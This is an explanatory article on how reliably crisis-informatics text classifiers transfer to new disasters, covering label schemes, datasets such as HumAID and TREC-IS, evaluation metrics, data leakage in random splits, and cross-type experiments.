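# How reliably text classifiers trained on past disasters sort social-media posts in new emergencies

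## What do these classifiers do in an emergency?

A text classifier, such as an e-mail spam filter, is a program that assigns a piece of text one or more labels from a fixed list. Emergency services and humanitarian organisations use text classifiers to sort social-media posts during floods, earthquakes, shootings and other disasters, because a large disaster produces more posts than any team can read. After the 2014 earthquake in Chile, one collection of English-language tweets reached about a quarter of a million in some 30 hours, according to *Wish you had a better way to make sense of Twitter* (2014), a first-hand account from a team building such a system.

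Researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2010s, under the name crisis informatics. They have nearly always used posts from Twitter (now X), because anyone could collect them for free. The company ended free access through its programming interface in 2023 (*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, 2025), and the large public collections of labelled disaster posts all date from before then.

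### From the post to the responder's queue

Suppose a river bursts its banks at Harnby, an invented town, and someone there posts: "Water over the sills on Mill Lane, neighbours both in their 80s stuck upstairs, please send a boat #HarnbyFlood".

This post reaches the classifier only if it matches a collection query. *AIDR* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) describes an early free platform called Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response (AIDR). The user starts by entering keywords or marking out a region, and the platform pulls matching tweets from the live stream. It collects the Mill Lane post because of the hashtag. Without the hashtag, probably only a query by place would find the post, and only if the phone had attached coordinates.

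In *CrisisLex*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues compared keyword and location queries for six disasters of 2012 and 2013. On average, 85.0% of the tweets from keyword queries concerned the disaster, but the keywords matched only 33.1% of the relevant tweets sent with coordinates from the affected areas. Of the tweets from location queries, only 12.4% concerned the disaster. Twitter's interface did not allow a query to combine keywords with a place. It also capped every query at 1% of all tweets, so collecting everything and filtering it afterwards was not possible either.

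A classifier called the relevance filter then separates posts about the disaster from all others. It should keep the Mill Lane post and discard "Harnby at home tonight, let's flood the away end with noise". Another classifier labels each remaining post by information type, such as a damage report, a request for help or an expression of sympathy. Each post also gets a priority, a label or score for how quickly a responder should see it. One model can assign both.

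The responder ultimately sees a queue of posts. TREC (2021), in guidelines for a contest among such systems, describes an officer who subscribes to the information types that matter for the job, so that a volunteer coordinator and a rescue controller get different posts from the same stream. The system should also remove repeats. Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021), in *HumAID*, filtered tweets collected during the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, by date, place, relevance and length, which left 224,876. Removing near-duplicates cut these to 29,451.

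Losses compound along this chain. If keywords catch a third of the relevant posts, the relevance filter keeps 90% of those and the type classifier recognises 60% of the rescue requests among them, then fewer than one rescue request in five reaches the controller's queue. The 90% and 60% are assumed figures, and the calculation also assumes that each stage loses posts independently of the others. Scores for a single classifier don't count the posts that the keyword query missed.

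### How a classifier learns from labelled posts

People label thousands of past posts, and a training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. This is called supervised learning, and nearly all the classifiers in such pipelines were trained this way before large language models.

The older kind of classifier works from word counts. In *Twitter as a Lifeline*, Imran, Mitra and Castillo (2016) deleted links, user names and very common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and represented each tweet by its single words and pairs of adjacent words. They kept the 1,000 most informative of these and trained three standard algorithms to predict the labels from them. In such a classifier, "stuck" may count towards a request for help and "prayers" towards sympathy. Any other word that happens to accompany a label in the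 training posts may also count towards it, including the name of a town where many people needed rescue.

Labels with few examples are hard to learn even when the training posts come from the same disaster as the test posts. In the tweets about the Chile earthquake, 0.54% concerned missing, trapped or found people. Imran and colleagues scored each algorithm on how well it ranked these tweets above the rest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. For reports of injured or dead people, which made up 5.6% of the tweets, the same algorithms scored 0.96 or 0.97.

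A word-count classifier cannot use a word that was not in its training posts. If the labelled posts all use "stuck", it learns nothing about "marooned". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reduces this problem. Google first trained it to fill in missing words in a very large body of ordinary text, which gave it similar internal representations for words that people use in similar ways. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled posts, and what it learns about "stuck" partly carries over to "marooned". RoBERTa, a later variant, appears in many of the same comparisons. The newest large language models can also classify posts zero-shot, which means they use written definitions of the labels and no labelled examples.

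### Two ways of labelling a post

Much of the research relies on two label schemes. One comes from HumAID (Human-Annotated Disaster Incidents Data), a dataset that Alam and colleagues published. Its labels are based on the information needs of humanitarian organisations, including the UN's office for humanitarian affairs, and each tweet gets exactly one label.

| HumAID label | Invented post from Harnby | Tweets in HumAID |
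|---|---|---|
| Caution and advice | "Flood warning extended to midnight, stay off the river path" | 5,404 |
| Displaced people and evacuations | "About 60 of us sleeping in the school gym tonight" | 4,036 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | "Station Road bridge has a hole in it the size of a van" | 8,163 |
| Injured or dead people | "Wall came down on Quay Street, ambulance just took two people away" | 7,321 |
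| Missing or found people | "Has anyone seen my dad? Last at the weir around 4" | 435 |
| Requests or urgent needs | The Mill Lane post | 2,619 |
| Rescue, volunteering or donation effort | "Our church is collecting blankets, drop them off until 9" | 21,278 |
| Sympathy and support | "Thinking of everyone in Harnby tonight" | 8,931 |
| Other relevant information | "River gauge at the mill reads 4.2 metres, a record" | 12,144 |
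| Not humanitarian | "Harnby flood on every channel, can't even watch the match" | 6,305 |

Another 560 tweets have an eleventh label, "don't know or can't judge". Researchers commonly leave this label out, as *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) does. The counts are very uneven, with 49 tweets about rescue, volunteering or donation for every tweet about a missing or found person.

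HumAID has no label for urgency. The other scheme does. It comes from the Incident Streams track (TREC-IS), a contest that ran from 2018 to 2021 within the Text REtrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its list has 25 information types, and a post gets as many of them as fit. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, in *Incident Streams 2020*, single out six as actionable, meaning the types that matter most to responders:

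| Actionable type | What the author of the post does | Invented post from Harnby |
|---|---|---|
| Request-GoodsServices | Asks for a particular good or service | "Care home on Elm Row needs a generator, oxygen machines on battery" |
| Request-SearchAndRescue | Asks for rescue, for themselves or others | The Mill Lane post |
| CallToAction-MovePeople | Tells people to leave an area or go to one | "Everyone below Church Street get out now, go to the school" |
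| Report-EmergingThreats | Reports a problem that may yet cost lives or cause damage | "Water is a foot from the substation" |
| Report-NewSubEvent | Reports something new that responders must deal with | "Wall just went on Quay Street, people under it" |
| Report-ServiceAvailable | Reports that someone is offering a service | "Surgery on the hill is open all night for anyone hurt" |

Eleven of the remaining nineteen are also reports: first-hand observations, second-hand observations, weather, locations, images or video, figures, official statements, clean-up, hashtags, news, and the original event that responders already know about. The others are calls for donations, calls for volunteers, requests for information, advice, sentiment, discussion, contextual information, and irrelevant posts. The Mill Lane post counts as a search-and-rescue request, a first-hand observation, and a location.

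The people who label the posts give each one of four priority levels. A competing system instead submits a score between 0 and 1, which the organisers convert to a level: up to 0.25 is low, above that and up to 0.5 is medium, up to 0.75 is high, and anything higher is critical. Typical critical posts call for rescue or evacuation, or report a new threat such as an aftershock or a second gunman. The organisers chose the six actionable types by ranking all 25 types by the average priority of their labelled posts and taking those at the top. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff found in *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* that official statements and shared images had overtaken reports of available services in this ranking.

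HumAID and TREC-IS categorize factual reports, expressions of feeling and irrelevant posts differently. HumAID divides factual reports among its labels for damage, casualties, missing people and displacement, and puts the rest in "other relevant information". TREC-IS puts most of them under the types that begin with "Report". Expressions of feeling go to "sympathy and support" in HumAID, which covers prayers and encouragement, and to the broader "Other-Sentiment" in TREC-IS. TREC-IS has an "Other-Irrelevant" type for irrelevant posts, while HumAID uses "not humanitarian" for any post without information about humanitarian aid, even one clearly about the disaster, such as the complaint about the television schedule.

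### The datasets

Five collections supply most of the training and test posts.

| Dataset | Events | Dates | Labelled tweets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisLexT6 | 6, including Hurricane Sandy, the Boston bombings and floods in Alberta and Queensland | October 2012 to July 2013 | 10,050 per event | Related to the disaster or not |
| CrisisLexT26 | 26, including the Colorado wildfires, Typhoon Pablo and the Glasgow helicopter crash | 2012 to 2013 | About 1,000 per event | Informativeness, six information types, source |
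| CrisisNLP | 19, including the Nepal earthquake, the Ebola outbreak and the loss of flight MH370 | 2013 to 2015 | About 50,000 | Nine information types for natural disasters, other lists for other events |
| HumAID | 19 hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires and floods, including Hurricane Harvey | 2016 to 2019 | 77,196 | Ten information types and "don't know" |
| TREC-IS | 98, including wildfires, shootings, explosions and COVID-19 | Contest editions 2018 to 2021 | 136,263 | 25 information types, four priority levels |

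An event here is one disaster or emergency, such as Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and its event type is the kind of disaster it is. HumAID has four event types, while TREC-IS and CrisisLexT26 cover a much wider range, from storms to shootings and industrial accidents.

The collections are not independent, because the TREC-IS organisers took some of their early events from CrisisLex and CrisisNLP. Their labels also differ. *What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens* (Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo, 2015) introduced CrisisLexT26, which has a single label for needs, requests and offers of supplies or services, so the Mill Lane post would get the same label as the one about the church collecting blankets. In CrisisNLP, it would come under missing, trapped or found people. Even the meaning of "relevant" varies. The labelling instructions for CrisisLexT6 counted a prayer for the victims as related to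 the disaster, while in CrisisLexT26 a post can be related and still not informative. A filter trained on CrisisLexT6 will therefore keep posts that one trained on CrisisLexT26 discards. *CrisisBench* (2020) merges eight collections, including CrisisLex and CrisisNLP, which required mapping their labels onto one another by hand. The result has 166,098 tweets labelled for informativeness and 141,533 for information type.

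The collections are still in use, though their posts are old. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) calls HumAID the most comprehensive English-language resource of its kind, and *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) tests current language models on it. The latest event in HumAID is an earthquake in Pakistan in September 2019.

### Counting right and wrong answers

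Suppose that a classifier has gone through 1,000 posts from Harnby, 50 of which really ask for rescue, with this result:

| | Rescue request | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are wanted, here 30 of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of wanted posts that the classifier flags, 30 of 50, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of unwanted posts that it flags, 30 of 950, or about 3%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the classifier would score 95%, the same as one that never flags anything.

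F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.55 for rescue requests and 0.97 for "something else". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' scores, 0.76, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 weights each label by its number of posts, which gives 0.95 for the same answers.

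The choice of average therefore matters a good deal when comparing papers. Alam and colleagues report weighted F1. With all HumAID events combined, a word-count classifier scored 0.731, BERT 0.758 and RoBERTa 0.760. That is a modest gain for much larger models, and every event in the test supplied both training and test posts. *HUMAID-NER* reports a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 on HumAID for transformer models, the family that includes BERT. Neither average gives the recall for urgent requests, which a rescue controller would probably ask for first.

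Most classifiers attach a confidence to each label, and a calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. To measure calibration error, analysts group posts by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 40 of the 60 flagged posts have an average confidence of 0.90 and 26 of them are right (a share of 0.65), while the other 20 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 4 are right (0.20). The gaps are 0.25 and 0.40, so the calibration error for the flagged posts is 0.30. A team that reads only posts above some confidence needs this error to be small. Fixed cut-offs on a priority score carry a similar risk, because ordinary posts get marked "critical" if scores run higher in one event than in another.

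### Why the new event is missing from the training data

A classifier can't be trained on posts from a new disaster until people have collected and labelled some. During the 2013 earthquake in Pakistan, the UN's humanitarian office asked for AIDR. Volunteers were called in within a few hours of the start of collection and labelled about 1,000 tweets in roughly six hours. About 200 of those were informative, which was enough to train a usable filter for informative tweets, the easiest case. At the rates in HumAID, 1,000 labelled tweets would contain some 34 urgent requests and five or six reports of missing or found people, too few for a classifier to learn much from.

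Imran and colleagues built AIDR around labels from the current emergency because they expected labels from past disasters to give lower accuracy. But new labels come late, and Alam and colleagues note that most of the actionable information on social media appears in the early hours, when no information is available from other sources. Imran and Castillo (2015) note in *Towards a Data-driven Approach to Identify Crisis-Related Topics in Social Media Streams* that an expert must choose the label categories at the onset, before anyone can know which ones people will mostly write about.

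In the first hours, then, any classifier that needs labelled posts has to learn from past disasters whose posts people have already labelled, called source events. It has to use what it learned there to sort posts from the new emergency, called the target event. When the Mill Lane post arrives, the training data may include thousands of tweets from Houston, Kerala and Kathmandu but none from Harnby.

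## How is transfer to a new event tested, and what can the test hide?

To estimate how a classifier will cope with the next disaster, researchers take labelled posts from past ones, train on some of them and score the classifier on the rest. What the score means depends on how they divide the posts. There are four common ways:

| Split | Training posts | Test posts | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
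| Random posts | Most posts from every event | The remaining posts from the same events | Accuracy on more posts from events the classifier already knows |
| Held-out events | All posts from some events | Posts from other events | Accuracy on a new event, often of a familiar type |
| Held-out event types | For example, floods and earthquakes | For example, shootings | Accuracy on a new kind of disaster |
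| By date | Events before a cut-off date | Events after it | Accuracy a team would have had at the time |

Randomly splitting posts into training and test sets is the easiest method to set up and is still common. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) uses CrisisBench's ready-made split, which divides posts rather than events, and keeps the event names only for supplementary analysis. *HUMAID-NER* balances its training and test sets by information type, also without holding out any event. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* gives each of ten HumAID events its own training and test posts. Scores from such splits are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't show how well any of them would do at Harnby.

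To test transfer to a new event, researchers run a cross-event test, which excludes all of that event's posts from training. If training also excludes every other event of the same type, the test is called cross-type. Cross-event tests need labelled posts from several disasters of one kind, so researchers run them less often than tests within a single event. In *Analysis of Detection Models for Disaster-Related Tweets*, Wiegmann, Kersten and colleagues consider single-event tests easy to study but lacking practical relevance.

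*Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2025) splits its data by date. This comes closest to the real position of a team facing a new emergency, because the platform and its users can also change between training and test. However, one cut-off date gives only one set of test events, whereas a researcher who holds out events can rotate them until each has been the target once. The TREC-IS contest holds out events but doesn't keep them in date order. Its 2021 test events included a 2016 temple fire in India, while the training data from earlier editions contained events from 2019 and 2020.

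### Near-copies and hashtags

Here is what a random split of the Harnby posts might produce:

| Training post | Test post | Label of both |
|---|---|---|
| "Station Road bridge shut, hole in it the size of a van #HarnbyFlood" | "RT @HarnbyNews: Station Road bridge shut, hole in it the size of a van" | Damage |
| "Gran's on the roof at 6 Weir Cottages, send a boat #HarnbySOS" | "Two kids and a dog, top of Ferry Lane #HarnbySOS" | Request for rescue |

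The classifier can label the first test post correctly because its training data contains a nearly identical post. In the second, only the hashtag suggests a request for rescue, and the classifier has learned the hashtag from the post about Gran. Neither the sentence about the bridge nor #HarnbySOS will help it label posts from the next flood, in another town.

Near-copies can substantially raise a classifier's test score when a random split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Suppose a collection of 1,000 posts includes 200 pairs of near-copies (400 posts), and a classifier gets 60% of unfamiliar posts right. If 200 posts are randomly chosen for the test set, about 80 of them belong to a pair, and about 64 of those have their near-copy in the training set. If the classifier gets these 64 right because it was trained on their near-copies, and gets 60% of the other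 136 right, its test accuracy is 73%, compared with the 60% it would get on a new event.

Collections of disaster tweets contain many copies. *CrisisBench* reports 2,270 exact duplicates among the CrisisLex tweets about the 2013 Queensland floods and 1,301 among those about the explosion in West, Texas, the same year. Removing exact and near duplicates cut the number of tweets labelled for informativeness by 15%. The paper compared tweets by their single words and pairs of adjacent words, and dropped one of any two whose similarity exceeded 0.75. No threshold separates copies from distinct tweets perfectly. Two tweets with the same headline about injuries at the Texas plant scored 0.744, so both stayed. Two with a newspaper headline about the Queensland floods scored 0.778 and counted as duplicates, although one added that friends in Brisbane had moved to a refuge, which a responder might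 want to know.

Removing duplicates also leaves hashtags and place names that appear in both training and test posts, because posts that share them can otherwise be quite different. Only holding out the whole event prevents a classifier from benefiting from this overlap. Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022), in *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, found that classifiers trained on TREC-IS tweets overfit to the events in their training data.

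### When a low score only means a hard task

Even a clean cross-event test doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier lost because the event was new. Some events are hard to sort whatever the training data. To separate the two, researchers need a second classifier, trained on the target event itself:

transfer loss = score after training on the target event − score after training only on other events

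Both scores must come from the same test posts. CrisisBench shows why this matters. A neural network trained on CrisisLex had a weighted F1 of 0.945 on CrisisLex test tweets and 0.689 on CrisisNLP, apparently a fall of 0.256. But a network of the same design trained on CrisisNLP reached only 0.832 there. The transfer loss was therefore 0.143, and the rest of the fall came from CrisisNLP being harder. (This was a transfer between datasets, so the 0.143 also includes differences in how people labelled them.)

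In *Rapid Classification of Crisis-Related Data on Social Networks using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Al Mannai and colleagues (2016) trained one version of an early kind of neural network on 70% of an event's tweets and another only on tweets from other events. They tested both on a separate 20% of the event's tweets. For separating informative tweets from the rest, they measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random informative tweet above a random uninformative one (guessing gives 50%). For assigning one of six labels, they measured macro-F1.

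| Target event | AUC: own event | AUC: other events | Loss | Macro-F1: own event | Macro-F1: other events | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal earthquake | 86.89% | 81.14% | 5.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| California earthquake | 81.21% | 62.08% | 19.13 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Typhoon Hagupit | 87.83% | 82.35% | 5.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Cyclone Pam | 94.17% | 85.62% | 8.55 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

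A low cross-event macro-F1 can reflect a hard task rather than poor transfer. Nepal's was only 0.51, but training on thousands of tweets from Nepal raised it only to 0.57, so most of the difficulty lay in the task. California had a much higher cross-event macro-F1, but on the informative task its score dropped by far the most when the classifier was trained on other events instead of on California's own tweets.

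That large loss is uncertain. Only 157 of the 1,929 California tweets were uninformative, which leaves about 31 in the test set. The loss shrank from 19 points to 10 when Nguyen and colleagues started the network from word representations learned on news articles instead of disaster tweets. The size of the loss also depends on the comparison classifier, which learns from a random split of the target event. Any near-copies left in the data raise its score and exaggerate the loss. If the event has few labelled posts, the classifier will be weak and the loss will look small.

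The choice of score can also hide a failure. Nguyen and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older algorithm, on other events and got a seemingly usable AUC of 78.93% on Nepal. The classifier flagged 902 of the 922 informative tweets, but also 1,144 of the 1,339 uninformative ones, a false-alarm rate of 85%. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks tweets, so it did not reflect that the cut-off between "informative" and "not" was wrong for the new event.

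### Posts that never reach the test

Most test tweets come from keyword queries, so measured recall doesn't account for posts that the queries missed. Nobody knows how well a classifier would do on those posts, but they may well be harder to classify because they lack the obvious vocabulary.

Kersten, Bongard and Klan came closer to live conditions in *Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*. They ran an already trained relevance filter over an archived stream of general tweets from 2012, about 2.1 million a day. People had labelled the tweets in it about particular events. On 24 October, the day of a hospital fire in Taiwan, the filter flagged nearly 52,000 tweets as crisis-related but found only 2 of the 25 labelled tweets about the fire. Its training data covered many kinds of disaster, though few of them may have resembled a hospital fire.

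The choice of negatives, meaning the posts a filter should reject, also affects the score. Some researchers draw them from quiet periods, as Wiegmann and colleagues did when they replaced all the original negatives in their data. Most such posts are about everyday topics and contain no disaster words, so a filter that only looks for the word "flood" rejects nearly all of them. In a live keyword stream, even the unwanted posts contain a keyword. A search for "flood" also returns a football fan's post about flooding the away end with noise, which the same filter would accept. For Hurricane Irma, *A Twitter Tale of Three Hurricanes* (2018) used the word "Irma" alone as one of its queries, which also matches posts about any person or product called Irma.

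### Pools and single assessors

TREC-IS has a different selection problem because its organisers can't label every tweet. The 2021 edition released an average of 34,742 tweets per event, so they chose which to label by a method called pooling. As Buntain and colleagues describe it, each competing system ranks an event's tweets 26 times, once for each of the 25 information types, by its confidence that a tweet belongs to that type, and once by priority. The organisers combine the top 10 or 20 tweets from every ranking into a pool, and a human assessor labels as many as time allows. In 2021 that averaged 2,555 tweets per event, about 7% of those released. A system gets no credit for finding an important tweet that never entered the pool.

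Pooling favours content that is common to many crises. Systems are most confident about posts that resemble their training data, such as prayers or mentions of a location, and they may all give a low rank to a post about something specific to one event. The organisers tested the effect by deepening the pools from 10 tweets per ranking to 20 for 13 events. Average F1 for information types fell in all 13, but the order of the five teams they compared stayed the same on that measure. So the TREC-IS data seem a fair guide to which system is better, but the scores are probably higher than the same systems would get on the whole stream.

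Assessors also gave high or critical priority to a smaller share of the relevant tweets in the deep pools (33%) than in the shallow ones (41%). In earlier editions the share was about 15%. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the increase may come from buying archived tweets instead of collecting them live, or from assessors becoming more willing to rate a post critical. If the assessors' standard changed, a classifier trained on the earlier labels would lose accuracy on the later ones because of that change alone.

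Most of these tweets had only one assessor because the budget didn't cover more, so no one knows how often two assessors would have agreed. Where possible, one person labelled a whole event, so a difference in scores between two events may partly be a difference between two assessors.

Other datasets give an idea of the likely noise. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

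kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If two people would agree on half the posts by chance and they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. *Weakly-supervised Fine-grained Event Recognition on Social Media Texts for Disaster Management* (2020) reports a kappa of 0.67 for two trained annotators on 600 tweets about Hurricane Harvey, after several rounds of refining the guidelines. In *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, annotators reached 0.81 on which places a disaster had affected but only 0.61 on what the impacts were. When annotators disagree this much, even an excellent classifier will often disagree with the labels, and in TREC-IS there is no way to tell how often.

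### The Hurricane Dorian test

A test from 2020 combines several of these problems. Padhee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, trained RoBERTa to recognise informative tweets about Hurricane Dorian, which struck the Bahamas in 2019. They had 1,208 labelled tweets and kept a fifth of them for testing. They then ran the classifier on tweets from three disasters of 2017:

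| Test event | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Dorian (random split) | 87.7% |
| Sri Lanka floods | 82.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 59.9% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 54.3% |

Oddly, a classifier trained on posts from one hurricane did well on floods in Sri Lanka but little better than chance on another hurricane.

Different definitions of "informative" may explain much of this result. Padhee and colleagues told their annotators to label a tweet informative only if it was about people asking for humanitarian help or about help being on its way. The 2017 tweets came from *CrisisMMD* (Alam, Ofli and Imran, 2018), which used a much wider definition that also included warnings, casualties, damaged buildings, blocked roads and maps of the disaster area. The Harnby post about the hole in the bridge is informative only under the wider definition. In *Detection of actionable tweets in crisis events*, Kruspe,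 Kersten and Klan (2021) call deciding which messages are relevant a major obstacle for the field, since the answer depends on who is using them and for what.

The mix of tweets also affects accuracy. About 60% of the Sri Lanka tweets were not informative even by the wide definition, against 25% to 35% for the other events. If half of the widely "informative" tweets were about help, a classifier that applied the narrow definition perfectly would be 80% accurate by the wide definition in Sri Lanka (the uninformative 60% plus half of the other 40%). In a hurricane with 30% uninformative tweets, it would be 65% accurate (that 30% plus half of the other 70%). The gap would be 15 points without any transfer error. The actual gaps were 22 and 28 points. The remainder could be real transfer loss, or tweets about help may have made up a smaller share in the two hurricanes.

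Some of the labels were wrong. In one example that Padhee and colleagues print, RoBERTa classified an advertisement for a knitted top called Irma as not informative. This counted as an error because the human label was "informative", although the advertisement isn't informative under either definition.

Measuring how much of the loss came from transfer would require either training RoBERTa on Harvey tweets with the wide labels and comparing it on the same test tweets, or relabelling the Harvey tweets by the narrow definition. The 87.7% for Dorian isn't a valid comparison because it comes from different tweets labelled under different rules. The results do show that a team can't assume a filter built for one purpose will serve another, even in the same kind of disaster.

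### How many events are enough?

The Dorian test had three target events, which is not unusual. *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift* (2020) trains on Hurricane Harvey and tests on Florence and Irma. Nguyen and colleagues had four targets. Seeberger and colleagues split their data by date, and their test sets hold four events from HumAID, six from CrisisLexT26 and nine from TREC-IS. The nine TREC-IS events contain only 74 requests or urgent needs in total.

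Thousands of test tweets can make such results look more certain than they are, because the sample size that matters for predicting accuracy in the next disaster is the number of events. The three Dorian transfer scores average 65%. If the three disasters are treated as a random sample of all disasters, the usual 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 29% to just over 100%. Labelling more tweets from the same three disasters would barely narrow it.

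An average is also of limited use to a team that faces one disaster. Besides the hospital fire, Kersten and colleagues tested their relevance filter on a tornado, where it found 153 of 156 relevant tweets, and on an explosion in Khartoum, where it found 3 of 63. Pooled recall across all three events was 65%, which does not reflect the filter's recall on any one of them. Researchers should therefore publish the score for every test event, along with the number of posts with each label, so that a team responding to a flood can see how much the scores varied across the floods tested.

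## Can a relevance filter recognise a disaster it has never seen?

A relevance filter usually works well on a new disaster if its training data include other disasters of the same type. If they don't, it tends to miss most of the relevant posts. The main evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, the largest of its kind at the time.

### A test on 46 disasters

Wiegmann and colleagues merged seven existing collections into the Disaster Tweet Corpus 2020, which holds over 120,000 English tweets from 46 disasters. They sorted the disasters into nine types. "Biological" covers the Ebola and MERS outbreaks of 2014, and "societal" covers the Boston bombing and a shooting at Los Angeles airport. The ninth type, "other", consists of the 2013 meteor impact in Russia and that year's haze in Singapore.

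The team removed duplicates and replaced every hashtag, link and user name with a placeholder, so a filter could not learn to treat a tag like #HarnbyFlood as a sign of relevance. The irrelevant tweets came from quiet periods and were easy to tell apart from the relevant ones.

The experiment compared three kinds of neural network. One was a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that detects informative sequences of three to five words. The other two used a language model, either BERT or Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, and only the small network that took those numbers as input was trained.

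For each of the eight named types, Wiegmann and colleagues trained specialised filters on 3,000 tweets, half from one or two disasters of that type and half unrelated to any disaster. They tested each filter on the remaining disasters of its own type and on disasters of the other types. They also trained general filters on the combined samples from all eight types. They ran the procedure six times, choosing the training disasters at random each time, which produced 162 filters.

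These are the average F1 scores of the specialised filters:

| Type of the test disasters | Disasters in the corpus | Filter for the same type | Filters for other types | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 2 | 0.953 | 0.340 | 0.613 |
| Earthquake | 11 | 0.923 | 0.556 | 0.368 |
| Flood | 9 | 0.867 | 0.511 | 0.356 |
| Hurricane | 9 | 0.933 | 0.497 | 0.436 |
| Industrial | 4 | 0.801 | 0.631 | 0.170 |
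| Societal | 2 | 0.826 | 0.380 | 0.446 |
| Transportation | 4 | 0.904 | 0.471 | 0.433 |
| Wildfire | 3 | 0.901 | 0.544 | 0.357 |
| Average | | 0.889 | 0.491 | 0.397 |

The filters averaged 0.889 on a new disaster of a familiar type and 0.491 on a disaster of another type. The difference of 0.397 measures the additional drop in performance from training on the wrong type of disaster. It is not a transfer loss in the sense used earlier, because no filter in the experiment learned from the target event itself.

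Some rows are based on very few disasters. The corpus has only two outbreaks, Ebola and MERS, so each filter was trained on one and tested on the other, and the 0.953 may be a poor guide to the next epidemic. The industrial disasters show the smallest fall, partly because their same-type score was already the lowest. They include a nightclub fire in Brazil and a building collapse at Savar in Bangladesh, which people would describe in quite different words even though both count as the same type.

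The exact level of the scores is also uncertain. A breakdown by network in the same paper gives lower averages, between 0.69 and 0.75 for the same disaster type and between 0.32 and 0.47 for other types, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Both sets show a large fall for other types, which in the breakdown by network ranges from about 0.28 for BERT to 0.42 for the CNN.

### Missed posts rather than false alarms

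The filters for other disaster types scored an F1 of 0.491 because they flagged too few tweets. They labelled 78% of all test tweets as unrelated, although half concerned a disaster.

Out of 1,000 test tweets, 500 were wanted and the average filter flagged only 221. Even if all 221 were correct, the filter found only 44% of the wanted tweets. On average, the filters wrongly flagged 4.8% of tweets from quiet periods. At that rate, about 24 of the 221 were false alarms and recall was closer to 39%. For the disease outbreaks, recall was at most 30%.

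A filter trained without any flood posts could therefore give a team at Harnby a short, mostly accurate list, but the team couldn't tell from the list how many relevant posts were missing.

It isn't clear how much a lower cut-off would help. If a filter trained on earthquakes gives flood posts middling scores and everyday posts very low ones, the team could recover many of the missing posts this way, but if it gives both the same low scores, no cut-off will separate them. F1 at a fixed cut-off doesn't distinguish these two cases, and Wiegmann and colleagues published no measure of ranking such as AUC.

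Running a separate filter for each of two simultaneous disasters, such as a flood and a wildfire, would be a poor way to sort their posts into two streams. Each filter would miss many posts about the other disaster but still flag some 40% of them. Wiegmann and colleagues also caution against interpreting a filter's failure to recognise other disasters as an ability to separate them.

In the stream test by Kersten and colleagues, a general filter from this same experiment missed nearly all the tweets about a hospital fire and an explosion in Khartoum. The researchers attributed the Khartoum result to the small number of explosion tweets in the filter's training data. The same filter found 55 of 56 tweets about Hurricane Sandy's landfall, but Sandy is one of the 46 disasters in the corpus, so it was not really an unseen event.

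Kersten and colleagues tried to recover missed tweets by grouping similar ones and keeping a whole group if the filter had flagged any of its members. This raised the number of hospital-fire tweets found from 2 to 13 out of 25. For Khartoum it added only one tweet, probably because the filter had flagged too few for grouping to find many more. The method also left more tweets to read, increasing the number kept that day from about 52,000 to 85,000.

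### Would a keyword list do as well?

Keyword lists are the obvious alternative, since they need no training. *Classifying Relevant Social Media Posts During Disasters* (2019) reports that public services at the time usually filtered posts by keyword, with staff doing most of the work.

Wiegmann and colleagues tested the CrisisLex word list by flagging every tweet that contained at least one of its terms. The list, too, failed mainly by missing relevant posts. Its recall was 0.453 and its precision 0.989, for an F1 of 0.621, and it flagged only 1.9% of the tweets from quiet periods.

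The word list scored 0.621, against 0.491 for the average specialised filter tested on a type of disaster it was not trained on. The list scored higher on six of the eight named types, all except wildfires and disease outbreaks. A team whose only trained filter is for the wrong kind of disaster may well be better off using the list. But filters trained on other disasters of the right type usually did much better than the list.

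The list did worst on disease outbreaks (F1 of 0.275) and on the meteor and the haze (0.258), the disasters its compilers were least likely to have had in mind. It had an advantage on other disasters because Olteanu and colleagues built it from six disasters of 2012 and 2013, most of which are in the test data.

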